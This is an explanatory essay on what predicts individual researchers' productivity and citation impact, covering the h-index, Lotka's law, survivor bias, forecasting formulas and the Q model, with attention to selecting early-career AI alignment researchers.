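# What predicts an individual researcher's productivity, and how far the findings apply to AI alignment research

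## Measuring a researcher's output and impact

The science of science is the study of how research gets done and who does it, using records such as publications, citations and job histories. One of its oldest questions is why some researchers produce so much more than others, and whether they can be identified early. The answer matters to universities, funders and the organisations that recruit people into AI alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Alignment research is a young field, and its newcomers often have short publication records or none. Nearly all the evidence comes from older fields such as physics, biology and economics, and it relies on a few measures and statistical ideas.

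### Papers, citations and the h-index

Productivity is how much research a person produces in a given time, and most studies measure it by counting papers. Impact is how much other people use the work. The usual stand-in for impact is a paper's citation count, the number of later papers that list it among their references.

Two invented researchers, Alvarez and Brandt, are each ten years into their careers. Alvarez has published 20 papers with 12 citations each. Brandt has published five, with 400, 60, 20, 10 and 5 citations.

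| | Alvarez | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20 | 5 |
| Total citations | 240 | 495 |
| Citations per paper | 12 | 99 |
| h-index | 12 | 5 |

The h-index in the last row is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Alvarez scores 12 because at least 12 papers have 12 citations each and none has 13. Brandt has only five papers, so cannot score above five, and would still score five if the best paper had 4,000 citations. A committee that sorts by papers or by h-index hires Alvarez, and one that sorts by total citations or citations per paper hires Brandt, because the two committees value different things.

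The physicist Hirsch proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) to avoid the faults of simpler measures. A count of papers ignores their importance. A few highly cited papers, perhaps with many coauthors, can inflate total citations, and average citations per paper penalise people who publish a lot. Hirsch conceded that the h-index also underrates researchers who, like Brandt, wrote a few seminal papers, and overrates those who work in large collaborations. Because it rises with age and can never fall, he suggested dividing it by the years since the researcher's first paper. Among physicists, he took a gain of about one point a year to indicate a successful scientist and about two points an outstanding one.

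In *Quality versus quantity in scientific impact*, Kaur, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) tested how much of a high h-index comes from volume by comparing each researcher with artificial copies. A copy keeps the year and subject of every paper the person wrote, but takes each paper's citation count from a randomly chosen paper of the same year and subject. They made 1,000 copies per person and recorded how often the real h-index matched or beat the copy's. Across nearly a million author records, about 30% of researchers beat almost all their copies and 22.5% beat almost none. The economist R. H. Coase, a Nobel laureate with a low h-index, did very well on this test. Some researchers with high h-indices did badly, because most people who published that many papers in those fields and years would have scored higher.

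### Comparing citations within a field and year

The copies had to match on subject and year because average citation counts vary widely with both. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that papers published in 1999 had received on average 38.67 citations in developmental biology, 5.97 in mathematics and 5.65 in aerospace engineering. Haematology papers from 1990 had averaged 41.05 citations, while those from 2004 had so far averaged 15.66.

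The standard remedy is to divide a paper's citation count, c, by the average for papers from its field and year, c₀. The result, c/c₀, is the paper's field-normalised score. An aerospace paper with 20 citations scores 20/5.65, or about 3.5. A developmental biology paper with 100 citations scores 100/38.67, or about 2.6, so the aerospace paper is more highly cited relative to its field and year.

Dividing by an average is fair only if citations are spread around the average in a similar way in every field. Otherwise a score of 3 might be routine in one field and rare in another. Radicchi and colleagues tested this by ranking papers from many fields in one list and looking at the top 20%, where each field should place about 20% of its papers. The standard deviation of the fields' shares was 12.4 percentage points with raw counts but only 1.15 with normalised scores, close to the 1.09 expected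 by chance. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011) reported a weaker result. Many fields did have similar distributions after rescaling, but those with few citations per paper, including parts of engineering and the social sciences, often did not. The paper still defended normalised scores, reasonably, since the remaining distortion is small compared with a sevenfold difference in averages.

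Normalising citation counts does not correct for late recognition. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, selected papers with equal citation counts two years after publication and found that their totals diverged in later years. Early and long-term citations are correlated for most papers, but not for those that end up with the most citations. This makes young researchers harder to judge by citations, because all of theirs are early.

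### How unevenly output is spread

A small minority of researchers produces a large part of the literature. In Poland, the most productive 1% of scientists account for about 10% of publications and the top 10% for about half, according to earlier work summarised in *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026). In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) counted 15.15 million author profiles worldwide in Scopus, a large publication database, for 1996 to 2011. Of these, 58.2% had papers in only one calendar year. Just under 1% had published every year, and their names were on 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with over 1,000 citations. These shares credit every named author equally, so a laboratory head gets as much credit as the student who ran the experiments.

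Alfred Lotka had described this pattern with a formula in 1926. He counted the papers listed under each name beginning with A or B in a ten-year index of chemistry, and did the same for a reference work on the history of physics. The number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there should be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. The fractions 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to π²/6, about 1.645, so about 61% of authors (1/1.645) should have exactly one paper and about 15% should have two.

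Lotka's original data came close to the inverse-square law. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, reworked them and found that 57.9% of the 6,891 chemists had one paper, with best-fitting exponents of 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. They also found that Lotka had left the most prolific authors out of his fit. For chemistry he stopped at 30 papers, although the most prolific chemist had 346, and this excluded about a sixth of all the papers. He then fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes, a method that statisticians now consider unreliable for this purpose. The inverse-square formula has to fail at some high number of papers in any case, because if it held without limit, the average number of papers per author would be infinite.

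Later tests have given a range of exponents. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) lists some literatures that fit the inverse square law and others that do not, including library science, where a 1974 study proposed an inverse fourth power. Some of the variation comes from how studies identify authors. *Federated Learning for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), a census of papers on machine learning for drones, gives an exponent of 2.33 when it identifies authors by name and 3.15 when it uses Scopus author codes. Under Lotka's formula, that change raises the expected share of authors with only one paper from about 71% to about 85%. The general pattern, in which most authors publish once and a few publish a great deal, has held for a century, but the exponent is not always exactly 2.

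Among established researchers, a different curve fits better. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, studied 26,876 Brazilian scientists who had held a competitive national fellowship. Their paper counts followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the counts formed a bell curve. The sample excludes anyone with fewer than ten papers, so it can't be used to test Lotka's claim about people who publish once.

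### Shockley's product of factors

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, offered that explanation in 1957 after looking at publication counts from research laboratories. To publish a paper, Shockley argued, a person must find a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up, take criticism well, submit the paper and see the revisions through. Someone who is hopeless at any one of these publishes nothing, however good they are at the rest. That suggests multiplying the abilities together:

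output = F₁ × F₂ × … × F₈

Modest differences between researchers can lead to very large differences in output if output is the product of several factors. With eight factors, a researcher who is 50% better than another on each one produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). If the factors were added instead, the better researcher would produce 50% more.

The model also leads to a lognormal curve, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. In the curve fitted to the Brazilian data, the median researcher has about 68 papers, and a researcher one standard deviation higher on the logarithmic scale has 2.1 times as many. Eight independent factors would produce that spread if a one-standard-deviation increase in each raised output by only about 30%.

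Shockley inferred the factors from the shape of the distribution without measuring them, and other processes produce the same shape. Frota and colleagues read their lognormal distribution as consistent with cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources and recognition that make later success more likely. These gains also multiply, as Shockley's factors do. A skewed distribution is therefore poor evidence of whether the people at the top have more ability.

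### Correlation, R² and AUC

Studies of what predicts success often report three statistics. One is the correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. At 0 there is no linear trend, and at 1 every point lies on a rising line. Among the Brazilian researchers, the correlation between the logarithms of paper count and number of distinct coauthors was 0.74, which is very strong for data about people.

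R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for, from 0 to 1. In a linear model with one predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.74 gives an R² of 0.55. Squaring shrinks weaker correlations proportionally more, so a correlation of 0.3, which would count as respectable in much of social science, accounts for 9% of the variation.

AUC applies when the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a person wins a permanent post. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When success is rare, most of the people selected can fail even if the AUC is high. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants will succeed, and a score has an AUC of 0.8. If the scores of both groups form bell curves of equal width, a shortlist of the top 100 will contain about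 21 people who succeed and 79 who don't. A random shortlist of 100 would contain about five who succeed.

### Predicting success and causing it

Any reliable predictor can help a selector identify researchers who will be productive, even if no one knows why it works, but a funder who wants to make researchers more productive needs to know which changes would raise their output. The correlation of 0.74 between collaborators and publications could arise because collaborators help people publish more, because productive people attract collaborators, or because a large laboratory brings both. Part of the correlation is also nearly automatic, because each new paper is a chance to add new co-authors.

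Frota and colleagues tried to infer from the distributions of paper and coauthor counts whether collaboration affects productivity or productivity affects collaboration. Among researchers with the same number of papers, coauthor counts varied as a simple random process would predict, but paper counts did not vary this way among researchers with the same number of coauthors. They concluded that productivity more plausibly affects collaboration than the reverse. But they describe the method as a lightweight form of causal inference, with no intervention and no information about which came first, and they cite a study of economists that found coauthorship did raise output. Given these caveats, I would not cut a collaboration budget based on their result.

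Two study designs give better evidence about causes. In a natural experiment, an event or rule outside the researchers' control sorts similar people into different conditions. For example, if a funder gives money to every applicant who scores above a cutoff, those just above and just below it should be nearly alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the money. The result applies mainly to people near the cutoff. A matched comparison pairs people who are alike on recorded traits, such as field, career age and past papers, but differ in the factor under study. It can cover far more people, but it cannot rule out that unrecorded differences, such as ambition, explain the result.

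### The people missing from the data

Many studies of careers use survivor samples, which include only people who stayed in research and so leave out the many who left. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 142,776 scientists from 38 countries who began publishing in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten.

Studying only the people who stayed in science can make risky choices look safer than they are. Suppose 100 students choose risky thesis topics and 100 choose safe ones. Of the students with risky topics, 10 succeed brilliantly and 90 leave science. Of the students with safe topics, 80 stay and have ordinary careers. Someone who later surveys the 90 remaining researchers will find that every risk-taker among them succeeded brilliantly, and may advise students to take risks.

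Real departures are not random either. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) covers authors at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. An author whose earlier output was one standard deviation higher had less than half the odds of disappearing from the data. Few of those who remain therefore have weak early records, and this range restriction can make early output look less informative than it was. *Survivors in science* (2025) compares men and women who lasted in research and does not extend its conclusions to all scientists. Researchers can also disappear from a database without giving up research. Kwiek and Szymula had to treat anyone who stopped publishing as having left, which would include a chemist who moved to a company laboratory and kept working.

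### What the counts leave out

None of the measures described so far capture that chemist's work, internal reports, most teaching or the time spent improving a colleague's draft. They capture little of a programmer's work either, since a widely used program may lead to only one citable paper or none. *Success in Science* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) surveyed more than 10,000 researchers in Poland and found that they see success as having four partly separate dimensions. International publication is central, and the others include formal promotion and national achievements.

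Paper counts are also easy to inflate by splitting one study into several papers or, more recently, by having AI tools do much of the writing. Citations are harder to inflate, but they do not measure whether a paper is correct, because researchers who refute a result also have to cite it.

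## Early publications as a predictor of later output

Researchers who publish a lot early in their careers usually keep doing so. Kwiek and Szymula (2025), in *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, followed 320,564 scientists in 38 countries and 16 fields. They compared output in early career (the fifth to 14th years of publishing), mid-career (the 15th to 24th years) and late career (2019 to 2023 for everyone). At each stage, they ranked the scientists in each field by output and divided them into ten equal groups. To measure output, they gave every coauthor full credit for a paper and gave more weight to papers in highly cited journals.

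If past output were unrelated to future output, 10% of the people in any one tenth would end up in each tenth at the next stage. The actual shares were very different.

| Move between tenths | Early to mid-career | Mid- to late career |
|---|---|---|
| Top to top | 52.4% | 53.8% |
| Bottom to bottom | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Bottom to top | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Top to bottom | 0.3% | 0.7% |

About half of the researchers in the top tenth stayed there, five times the share expected by chance. Only 162 people rose from the bottom tenth to the top tenth between early and mid-career, and 436, or 1.4% of the late-career top tenth, did so between mid- and late career. Most newcomers to the top tenth came from just below it, and 84% of the mid-career top tenth had been in the top three tenths early in their careers.

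A scientist in the early-career top tenth had a 52% chance of being in the mid-career top tenth, compared with about 5% for everyone else. The published counts imply an AUC of about 0.87 for predicting who will be in the mid-career top tenth from each scientist's early-career tenth. That is high, but 48% of the early top tenth had dropped out of it by mid-career. The share who stayed in the top tenth was highest in mathematics (57.9%) and lowest in computer science (48.2%).

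Each of these figures covers a single step, and fewer people stay at the top over several steps. Kwiek and Szymula cite work by Abramo, D'Angelo and Soldatenkova on 2,883 top performers in Italy. About 55% of them kept that rank for two consecutive four-year periods, and 35% for three.

### How early the early record was

Kwiek and Szymula sampled only researchers who had been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. Their earlier work on attrition found that about half of new authors stop publishing within ten years. The 52% is therefore the chance of staying at the top for someone who goes on to have a long career, which no selector can know in advance. Suppose that 30 of 100 highly productive young researchers leave science early. If 52% of the other 70 are in the top tenth at mid-career, only about 36 of the original 100 have stayed at the top.

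Range restriction works in the opposite direction. Researchers with weak records are more likely to leave, and if those who left were counted as having zero output afterwards, low productivity would look more persistent than it does among those who stay.

The study's "early" stage also leaves out the first four years of publishing and covers the next ten, long enough for good and bad luck to even out. Fellowships that choose among doctoral students or recent graduates have little to judge beyond work from those first four years, often only one or two papers. The study doesn't show how well those papers predict later output.

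For the youngest scientists in the sample, the mid- to late-career figures may also make output look more stable than it was, because some of the same papers may count towards both stages. A scientist who first published in 1998, for example, reached the 24th year of publishing in 2022, which is inside the late-career window of 2019 to 2023.

Kwiek and Szymula also found that researchers with more coauthors had higher odds of reaching the mid-career top tenth, especially in fields with small teams. In economics, business, psychology and mathematics, each extra coauthor on a typical paper was associated with 25% to 40% higher odds. This doesn't clearly support advising young researchers to join bigger teams, because the paper is inconsistent about when team size and international collaboration were measured. The methods section defines both over the whole career, while the results tables label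 them as early- or mid-career measures. If the methods section is right, neither is an early predictor, because both would include a successful scientist's later collaborations.

Persistent output could come from lasting differences in ability and motivation or from cumulative advantage. Kwiek and Szymula say that both may contribute and that their data cannot separate their effects.

### A formula for the future h-index

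A hiring committee would like a forecast for each candidate. Acuna, Allesina and Kording offered one in *Future impact* (2012), a short article in *Nature* that came with an online calculator. Their main sample was 3,085 neuroscientists, according to the blog post *Predicting h-index*. The formula adds up five facts about a researcher's record:

future h-index = b₀ + b₁h + b₂√n + b₃t + b₄j + b₅q

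Here h is the current h-index, n is the number of papers, t is the number of years since the first paper, j is the number of different journals the researcher has published in, and q is the number of papers in high-impact journals. The square root makes each extra paper count less than the one before, so going from 4 papers to 9 adds as much as going from 9 to 16. The weights, b₀ to b₅, are the values that best fit past careers, and they depend on how many years ahead the forecast is.

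The formula predicted the h-index with an R² of 0.92 one year ahead, 0.67 at five years and 0.48 at ten. Kording's university announced in *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, 2012) that the formula was more than twice as accurate as the h-index alone. The article recommended the formula to funders and hiring committees that have too many applications to read closely.

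An R² of 0.67 still leaves large errors for individuals. The typical error is 57% (the square root of 1 − 0.67) of the standard deviation of people's actual h-indices. If that standard deviation were 10 points, forecasts would typically be off by about six, enough to reverse the order of many pairs of candidates. Simply Statistics' *What's wrong with the predicting h-index paper* (2012) criticized both the article and the calculator for omitting any such margin of error.

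### Why a total that cannot fall is easy to predict

Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) raised a more serious objection in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science*. The h-index never falls, so a forecast of someone's h-index in five years consists largely of points they already have.

Suppose success is pure luck. Each year, every researcher tosses a coin and gains two h-index points for heads and none for tails. After ten years, Chen has 14 points and Dubois has 6. Each can expect to gain five more in the next five years, so the best forecasts are 19 for Chen and 11 for Dubois. Chen will almost certainly still be ahead, and the forecasts will look good, although no one can predict who will gain more points from then on.

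Penner and colleagues worked out how accurate forecasts would seem in a world like this. The correlation between a researcher's h-index after t years and the same person's h-index Δt years later is √(t/(t + Δt)). Squaring it gives

R² = t/(t + Δt)

For a forecast from year 10 to year 15, R² is 10/15, or 0.67. Acuna and colleagues reported the same figure for their five-year forecasts. The exact match is a coincidence, because not all the researchers in their sample were at year 10, but the calculation shows that an R² of 0.67 can arise without any foresight.

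| Years since first paper | R² for the h-index five years later | R² for points gained in those five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 |

In this hypothetical world, forecasts seem worse for young researchers only because they have fewer h-index points already. Mixing career stages in one sample raises R² further. Someone 20 years into a career usually has a higher h-index than someone three years in, and will still have a higher one in five years, so a formula that includes career age can look accurate without distinguishing between people of the same career age.

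Real careers showed the same weaknesses. *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (Penner, Pan and colleagues, 2013) tested the formula on 100 assistant professors, two from each of the top 50 physics departments in the United States. When all career ages were pooled, the formula did respectably up to about six years ahead. It did much worse on forecasts made from only the first, second or third year of a career, which are the forecasts most hiring committees would need.

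The longer paper covered 762 physicists, biologists and mathematicians. Penner and colleagues built artificial careers by drawing each year's h-index gain at random from the real gains of physicists. A simple forecast of these random careers had a higher R² than Acuna's formula did on real ones. R² was also high when they shuffled real papers among researchers, keeping only the number each person had published each year. They took this as more evidence of a statistical artefact, but the shuffle is a less convincing test because it preserves differences in productivity. If some people reliably publish more than others, part of their future h-index really is predictable.

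Penner and colleagues then predicted the increase in a researcher's h-index instead of its total, and accuracy fell sharply. It was lowest in the samples of younger researchers, including the assistant professors. Among prominent scientists, career age made little difference to accuracy after the first two years, but predictions based on only the first year of publishing were poor.

Some of the points gained come from old work, because papers written before the forecast keep collecting citations. In *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, Mazloumian (2012) found that citations to a scientist's existing papers were predictable, but citations to future papers were hardly predictable. Penner and colleagues' results were slightly more positive. They counted only citations received in the same five-year period in which a paper was published, and found a low but real correlation between one period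 and the next among prominent physicists, and a much smaller one among young researchers. A test limited to new papers is the most relevant to an employer, because a new employee's existing papers will collect citations wherever that person works.

This objection largely doesn't apply to Kwiek and Szymula's study. It counts the papers published in each period, so a scientist who stopped publishing after year 14 would fall to the bottom. The evidence as a whole suggests that we can predict fairly well how much an established researcher will publish, but not how much others will cite a young researcher's future papers.

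*Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research*, a small study at the University of Nevada, Reno, illustrates the limits of the h-index for choosing among similar people. Junior faculty who later succeeded had started with an average h-index of 12.0, and the others with 10.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of them had already won faculty jobs, so the sample is range-restricted, but hiring and funding panels usually choose from a similarly narrow group.

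### Few careers follow the average curve

Researchers can keep roughly the same rank in output over decades even if their output varies greatly from year to year. For about 60 years, studies described a standard career in which productivity rises quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, tested this on 2,453 computer science faculty at US and Canadian universities that award doctorates in the subject. The faculty's average productivity roughly followed the standard curve, peaking about five years after hiring, declining for another five and then levelling off.

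To see how many individuals followed the curve, Way and colleagues fitted a line that could bend once to the yearly paper counts of each of the 1,091 people with careers of 10 to 25 years. A career matched the standard story if the bend came within ten years of hiring and output rose before it, then fell more slowly than it had risen. Only 20.1% of careers matched. In other careers, output kept rising, declined from the start, or fell before it rose. The most common best year was the fifth, but only 41.9% of people had their best year within the first six.

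Some of this variety is probably noise. The bent line fit better than a straight one, by a statistical test, for only a third of the 1,091 people, so many of the others had no clear turning point. The sample also leaves out anyone who had retired or left academia before 2011, whose output may have declined more. The result is still a good reason not to extrapolate from a few years of publications. Someone who published two papers last year and five this year may not be on a rising path, and a third year with few papers would be weak evidence of decline.

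### Career length and total output

Total output depends on how long people stay in research as well as on how fast they publish. If researchers in two groups each publish two papers a year, but careers last 12 years in one group and nine in the other, their totals will be 24 and 18 papers per researcher. Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the second group was 25% less productive.

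Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, found that much of the gap between men's and women's total output is explained by women's shorter publishing careers and higher dropout rates. They reconstructed the careers of over 1.5 million authors in 83 countries who stopped publishing between 1955 and 2010. According to the summary in *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists*, the gap in total papers grew from nearly 10% in the 1950s to about 35% in the 2000s, even as women's share of authors rose from 12% to 35%. Yet men and women published at similar rates per year. *Gender differences in collaboration and career progression in physics* also reports that women in physics have shorter publishing careers and a lower chance of ever leading a research group.

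Career length does not fully explain the gender gap in output. Everyone in Kwiek and Szymula's sample had lasted at least 25 years, yet men had higher odds of reaching the mid-career top tenth in 13 of the 16 fields, after adjustment for whether they had been in the early top tenth. Men's odds were 7% higher in computer science and 127% higher in neuroscience. These comparisons concern only the most prolific tenth, where a gap can exist even if men and women have similar average rates.

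Early records are best compared by dividing a person's number of papers by the years in which they were doing research. A candidate with four papers from two years of research has a higher rate than one with six papers from five years. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that an organisation that wants more research in total may gain as much from keeping people as from picking those who publish fastest.

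### Early citation success

In *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo (2023) looked back at the first five years of the careers of the 100 researchers with the highest h-indices in each of eight fields, including genetics, development economics and philosophy of science. In those five years, 77% had published in one of their field's top five journals, 68% had published most of their papers in the top quarter of journals, 47% had worked at a top-25 university and 27% had written a paper with another member of the top 100. Overall, 92% had at least one of these advantages.

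These percentages give the share of prominent researchers who had an early paper in a top journal, but a selector needs to know what share of young researchers with such a paper will become prominent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 young researchers will become prominent, and that 77 of those 100 publish early in a top journal, as do 10% of the other 9,900 (990 people). Then only 77 of the 1,067 people with an early top-journal paper, or about 7%, will become prominent. That is seven times the average rate, but a selector who relied on early papers would still be wrong about 93% of the time.

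Krauss and colleagues also tried to predict how members of this elite would rank against each other 20 years after their first papers. Their model used the four early advantages, gender and location. It correctly identified 38% of those who ended up in the top quarter and 40% of those in the bottom quarter, compared with 25% by guessing. The h-index at five years was a better predictor, but the later h-index it predicted included the same points, so Penner's objection applies. A hit rate of 38% is useful, but it falls well short of showing that early factors "largely determine" later impact.

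Extremely rapid success can be a warning sign. Ioannidis, Vall-llosera Camps and Haunschild (2025), in *Features and signals in precocious citation impact*, studied scientists who became top-cited within five years of their first publication. Top-cited mostly meant the top 2% of a subfield on a score that combines citations, h-index and position in the author list. Scientists on the 2023 list had typically first published 36 years before. The number who reached the list within five years rose from 28 in 2019 to 66 in 2023. Of those 66, 59 were genuine cases and the rest were journalists or database errors.

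Some of these people may simply be brilliant. Others may have bought authorship of fake papers, which AI tools may have made easier to produce, or joined groups that agree to cite each other. Ioannidis and colleagues checked for eight signals of possible manipulation. Of the 59 authors, 18 cited themselves more often than 95% of top-cited authors in their field did, 12 would have missed the list without self-citations, and four had published more than 60 full papers in one year. All eight signals were more common in this group than among top-cited scientists in general.

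The signals do not prove misconduct. One is working in a less developed country, and another is working in one of four subfields, including artificial intelligence, where very fast risers are unusually common. Neither is evidence of how a particular person behaved, and Ioannidis and colleagues call for safeguards against discrimination by country. Honest work in artificial intelligence can also collect citations quickly because the field is growing fast.

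Retractions are stronger evidence, though they can also follow honest mistakes. Of 86 authors who had risen this fast in the lists for 2017 to 2020, 17 had at least one retracted paper by October 2024. For 14 of the 17, the first retraction came after they had reached a top-cited list. A committee that checked these 14 authors' records when they reached the list would have found outstanding numbers and no retractions. It could have discovered the problem only by examining the papers and who was citing them.

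## Separating a researcher's ability from the luck of single papers

A young researcher with one famous paper may be unusually able, or may be an average researcher who got lucky once. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to tell the two apart. It gives each researcher a single number, Q, that stays fixed throughout their career, and treats any difference in how well that person's papers do as luck. The method builds on a finding about when people publish their most-cited work.

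### When the most-cited paper comes

Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they called the random impact rule. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one in every five years, and they counted each paper's citations in its first ten years. Nobel Prizes have also gone to work from both ends of a career. Frank Wilczek won the physics prize for his first paper, and John Fenn published the work that won him the chemistry prize after Yale had forced him to retire.

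They tested the rule by shuffling careers. Kenneth Wilson, another Nobel laureate, published 48 papers, and the most cited was the 17th, nine years after his first. Shuffling his career means keeping the date of every paper but randomly reassigning the 48 citation counts, so that his most cited paper might be the third or the fortieth. If physicists got better with experience, their most cited papers would come later in their real careers than in the shuffled ones, and if they burned out, earlier. Across the whole sample, the real and shuffled dates were statistically indistinguishable. The rule concerns only a person's most cited paper, so hot streaks, in which several of a person's best works come close together, are still possible.

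Great work does tend to come early in a career when timing is measured in years instead of papers. Most of the physicists' biggest hits came within 20 years of their first paper. The shuffled careers had the same pattern, so the cause must be how many papers people publish in each period, not how good those papers are. Suppose a researcher publishes 30 papers in the first 20 years and 10 in the next 15. If each paper is equally likely to be the biggest hit, there is a 75% chance that the hit comes in the first 20 years. Part of the late decline in the physicists' data occurs because the sample required only 20 years of publishing, and people who have stopped publishing can't have hits.

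The rule also holds, at least approximately, outside physics. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found it in film, music, books and 14 scientific fields. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested it on programmers, measuring impact by how many other software packages depended on a person's work. On a scale where 1 is the end of a career, the biggest hit came at 0.548 on average, against 0.562 if timing were pure chance. This small shift towards earlier work is statistically clear because the test covered more than 12,000 careers, but it has little practical importance.

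University faculty in the United States are an exception to the random impact rule. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 people for five years before and after they won tenure, a permanent post that usually follows several years of probation. Their most-cited papers tended to come before tenure, although the rule held in comparison groups of researchers who were not on the tenure track. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the threat of losing the job brings out people's best work. Selection could also produce some of this pattern, because universities award tenure partly for past papers, so only a lucky hit before tenure could help a person get into the sample.

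### One number for each researcher

Researchers can still differ in ability even if the timing of their best work is random. Sinatra and colleagues first tested a model in which researchers differ only in how many papers they publish. Each paper's citations are drawn at random from the same distribution, so prolific researchers have bigger hits only because they publish more. This luck-only model did not match how the citations of a researcher's best paper rise with the number of papers they write. It also failed to explain why researchers with the biggest hits tend to have well-cited papers in general. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) pointed out that Sinatra and colleagues had calculated the luck-only curve incorrectly in the second comparison. When Simkin corrected the mistake in his own simulated data, the luck-only model still did worse, but by much less.

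The model they settled on has one extra term:

c₁₀ = Q × p

Here c₁₀ is a paper's citations after ten years, Q is specific to the researcher, and p is a random draw for each paper. All researchers draw p from the same distribution, whatever their Q and however much they publish. A researcher with a high Q can still write a paper that nobody cites if its p is low, but a very highly cited paper usually needs both a high Q and a high p.

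In logarithms, the model is log c₁₀ = log Q + log p, and both terms follow bell curves. Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.21 for log Q and 0.93 for log p, using natural logarithms. Differences between researchers therefore account for about 18% of the variation in log citations (0.21 out of 1.14), and differences between papers by the same researcher account for the other 82%. A researcher one standard deviation above average on log Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations as an average researcher with the same p. A paper one standard deviation above average on log p gets about 2.6 times as many citations as an average paper by the same researcher.

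p includes everything that varies from one of a person's papers to the next, so "luck" is a loose name for it. A researcher who spends three years on one paper and three weeks on another may know quite well which will do better.

The estimate of Q is the average logarithm of the citations to each of a researcher's papers, minus the average of log p (0.92 in this sample), converted back from a logarithm. For a physicist with three papers cited 4, 10 and 25 times, the typical count is 10 (the cube root of 4 × 10 × 25). Dividing by 2.5, which is e^0.92, gives a Q of about 4, roughly one standard deviation above the average physicist. If the best paper had 250 citations instead of 25, the estimate would rise to 8.6. In a career of 20 papers, a tenfold increase in one paper's citations would raise Q by only 12%, so a single hit has little effect on the estimate only when the researcher has many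 other papers.

Three physicists in the sample had each published about 100 papers, but their Qs were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. A higher Q raises the citations of a physicist's best paper more than writing extra papers does. According to the model, someone with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, and writing another 100 would raise that number by only about seven. Someone with a Q of 10 can expect a best paper with 250 citations, and writing twice as many papers would add more than 50. These counts are low because they include only citations from other *Physical Review* papers.

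Q is also only loosely related to productivity. The fitted values imply a correlation of about 0.34 between the logarithms of Q and paper count. Persistence in output, described in the previous section, is therefore mostly separate from persistence in impact.

Sinatra and colleagues tested whether Q stays constant by estimating it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence that Q did not generally rise or fall across the group. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because with 25 papers in each half, chance alone can make the two estimates differ by a factor of up to 1.7, so a real change of 50% could easily go unnoticed.

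### How many papers a usable estimate needs

Because p varies so much, a few papers give only a rough estimate of Q. The error in an estimate of log Q from n papers has a standard deviation of √(0.93/n). After five papers this is 0.43, so the estimate of Q is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The standard deviation of log Q between physicists is 0.46 (√0.21), or a factor of 1.6, so the error after five papers is almost as large as the differences a selector is trying to detect. After 20 papers, the error falls to 0.22, less than half the spread between physicists.

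The same variances give the share of the variation in estimated Qs that reflects real differences between people, which is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93/n) when each person has n papers. They also give the chance of correctly picking which of two researchers with n papers each has the higher Q, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Papers per person | Typical error in Q | Variation that is real | Chance of picking the higher Q |
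|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.6 | 18% | 64% |
| 3 | factor of 1.7 | 40% | 72% |
| 5 | factor of 1.5 | 53% | 76% |
| 20 | factor of 1.2 | 82% | 86% |
| 50 | factor of 1.1 | 92% | 91% |

Suppose a candidate has three papers whose typical citation count is twice the average. Only 40% of the variation at three papers reflects differences in Q, so the best guess is that the candidate's Q is 1.3 times the average (2 to the power of 0.4), with about a one in five chance that it is below average. If the candidate had 20 papers with the same typical count, the best guess would be 1.8 times the average, and the chance of a below-average Q would be under 1%. If the only evidence is a single paper with ten times the usual citations, the best guess is only 1.5 times the average.

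Three papers are still worth looking at, since they raise the chance of choosing correctly between two candidates from 50% to 72%. But a selector who ranks 100 candidates by the citations of three papers each will put many pairs in the wrong order.

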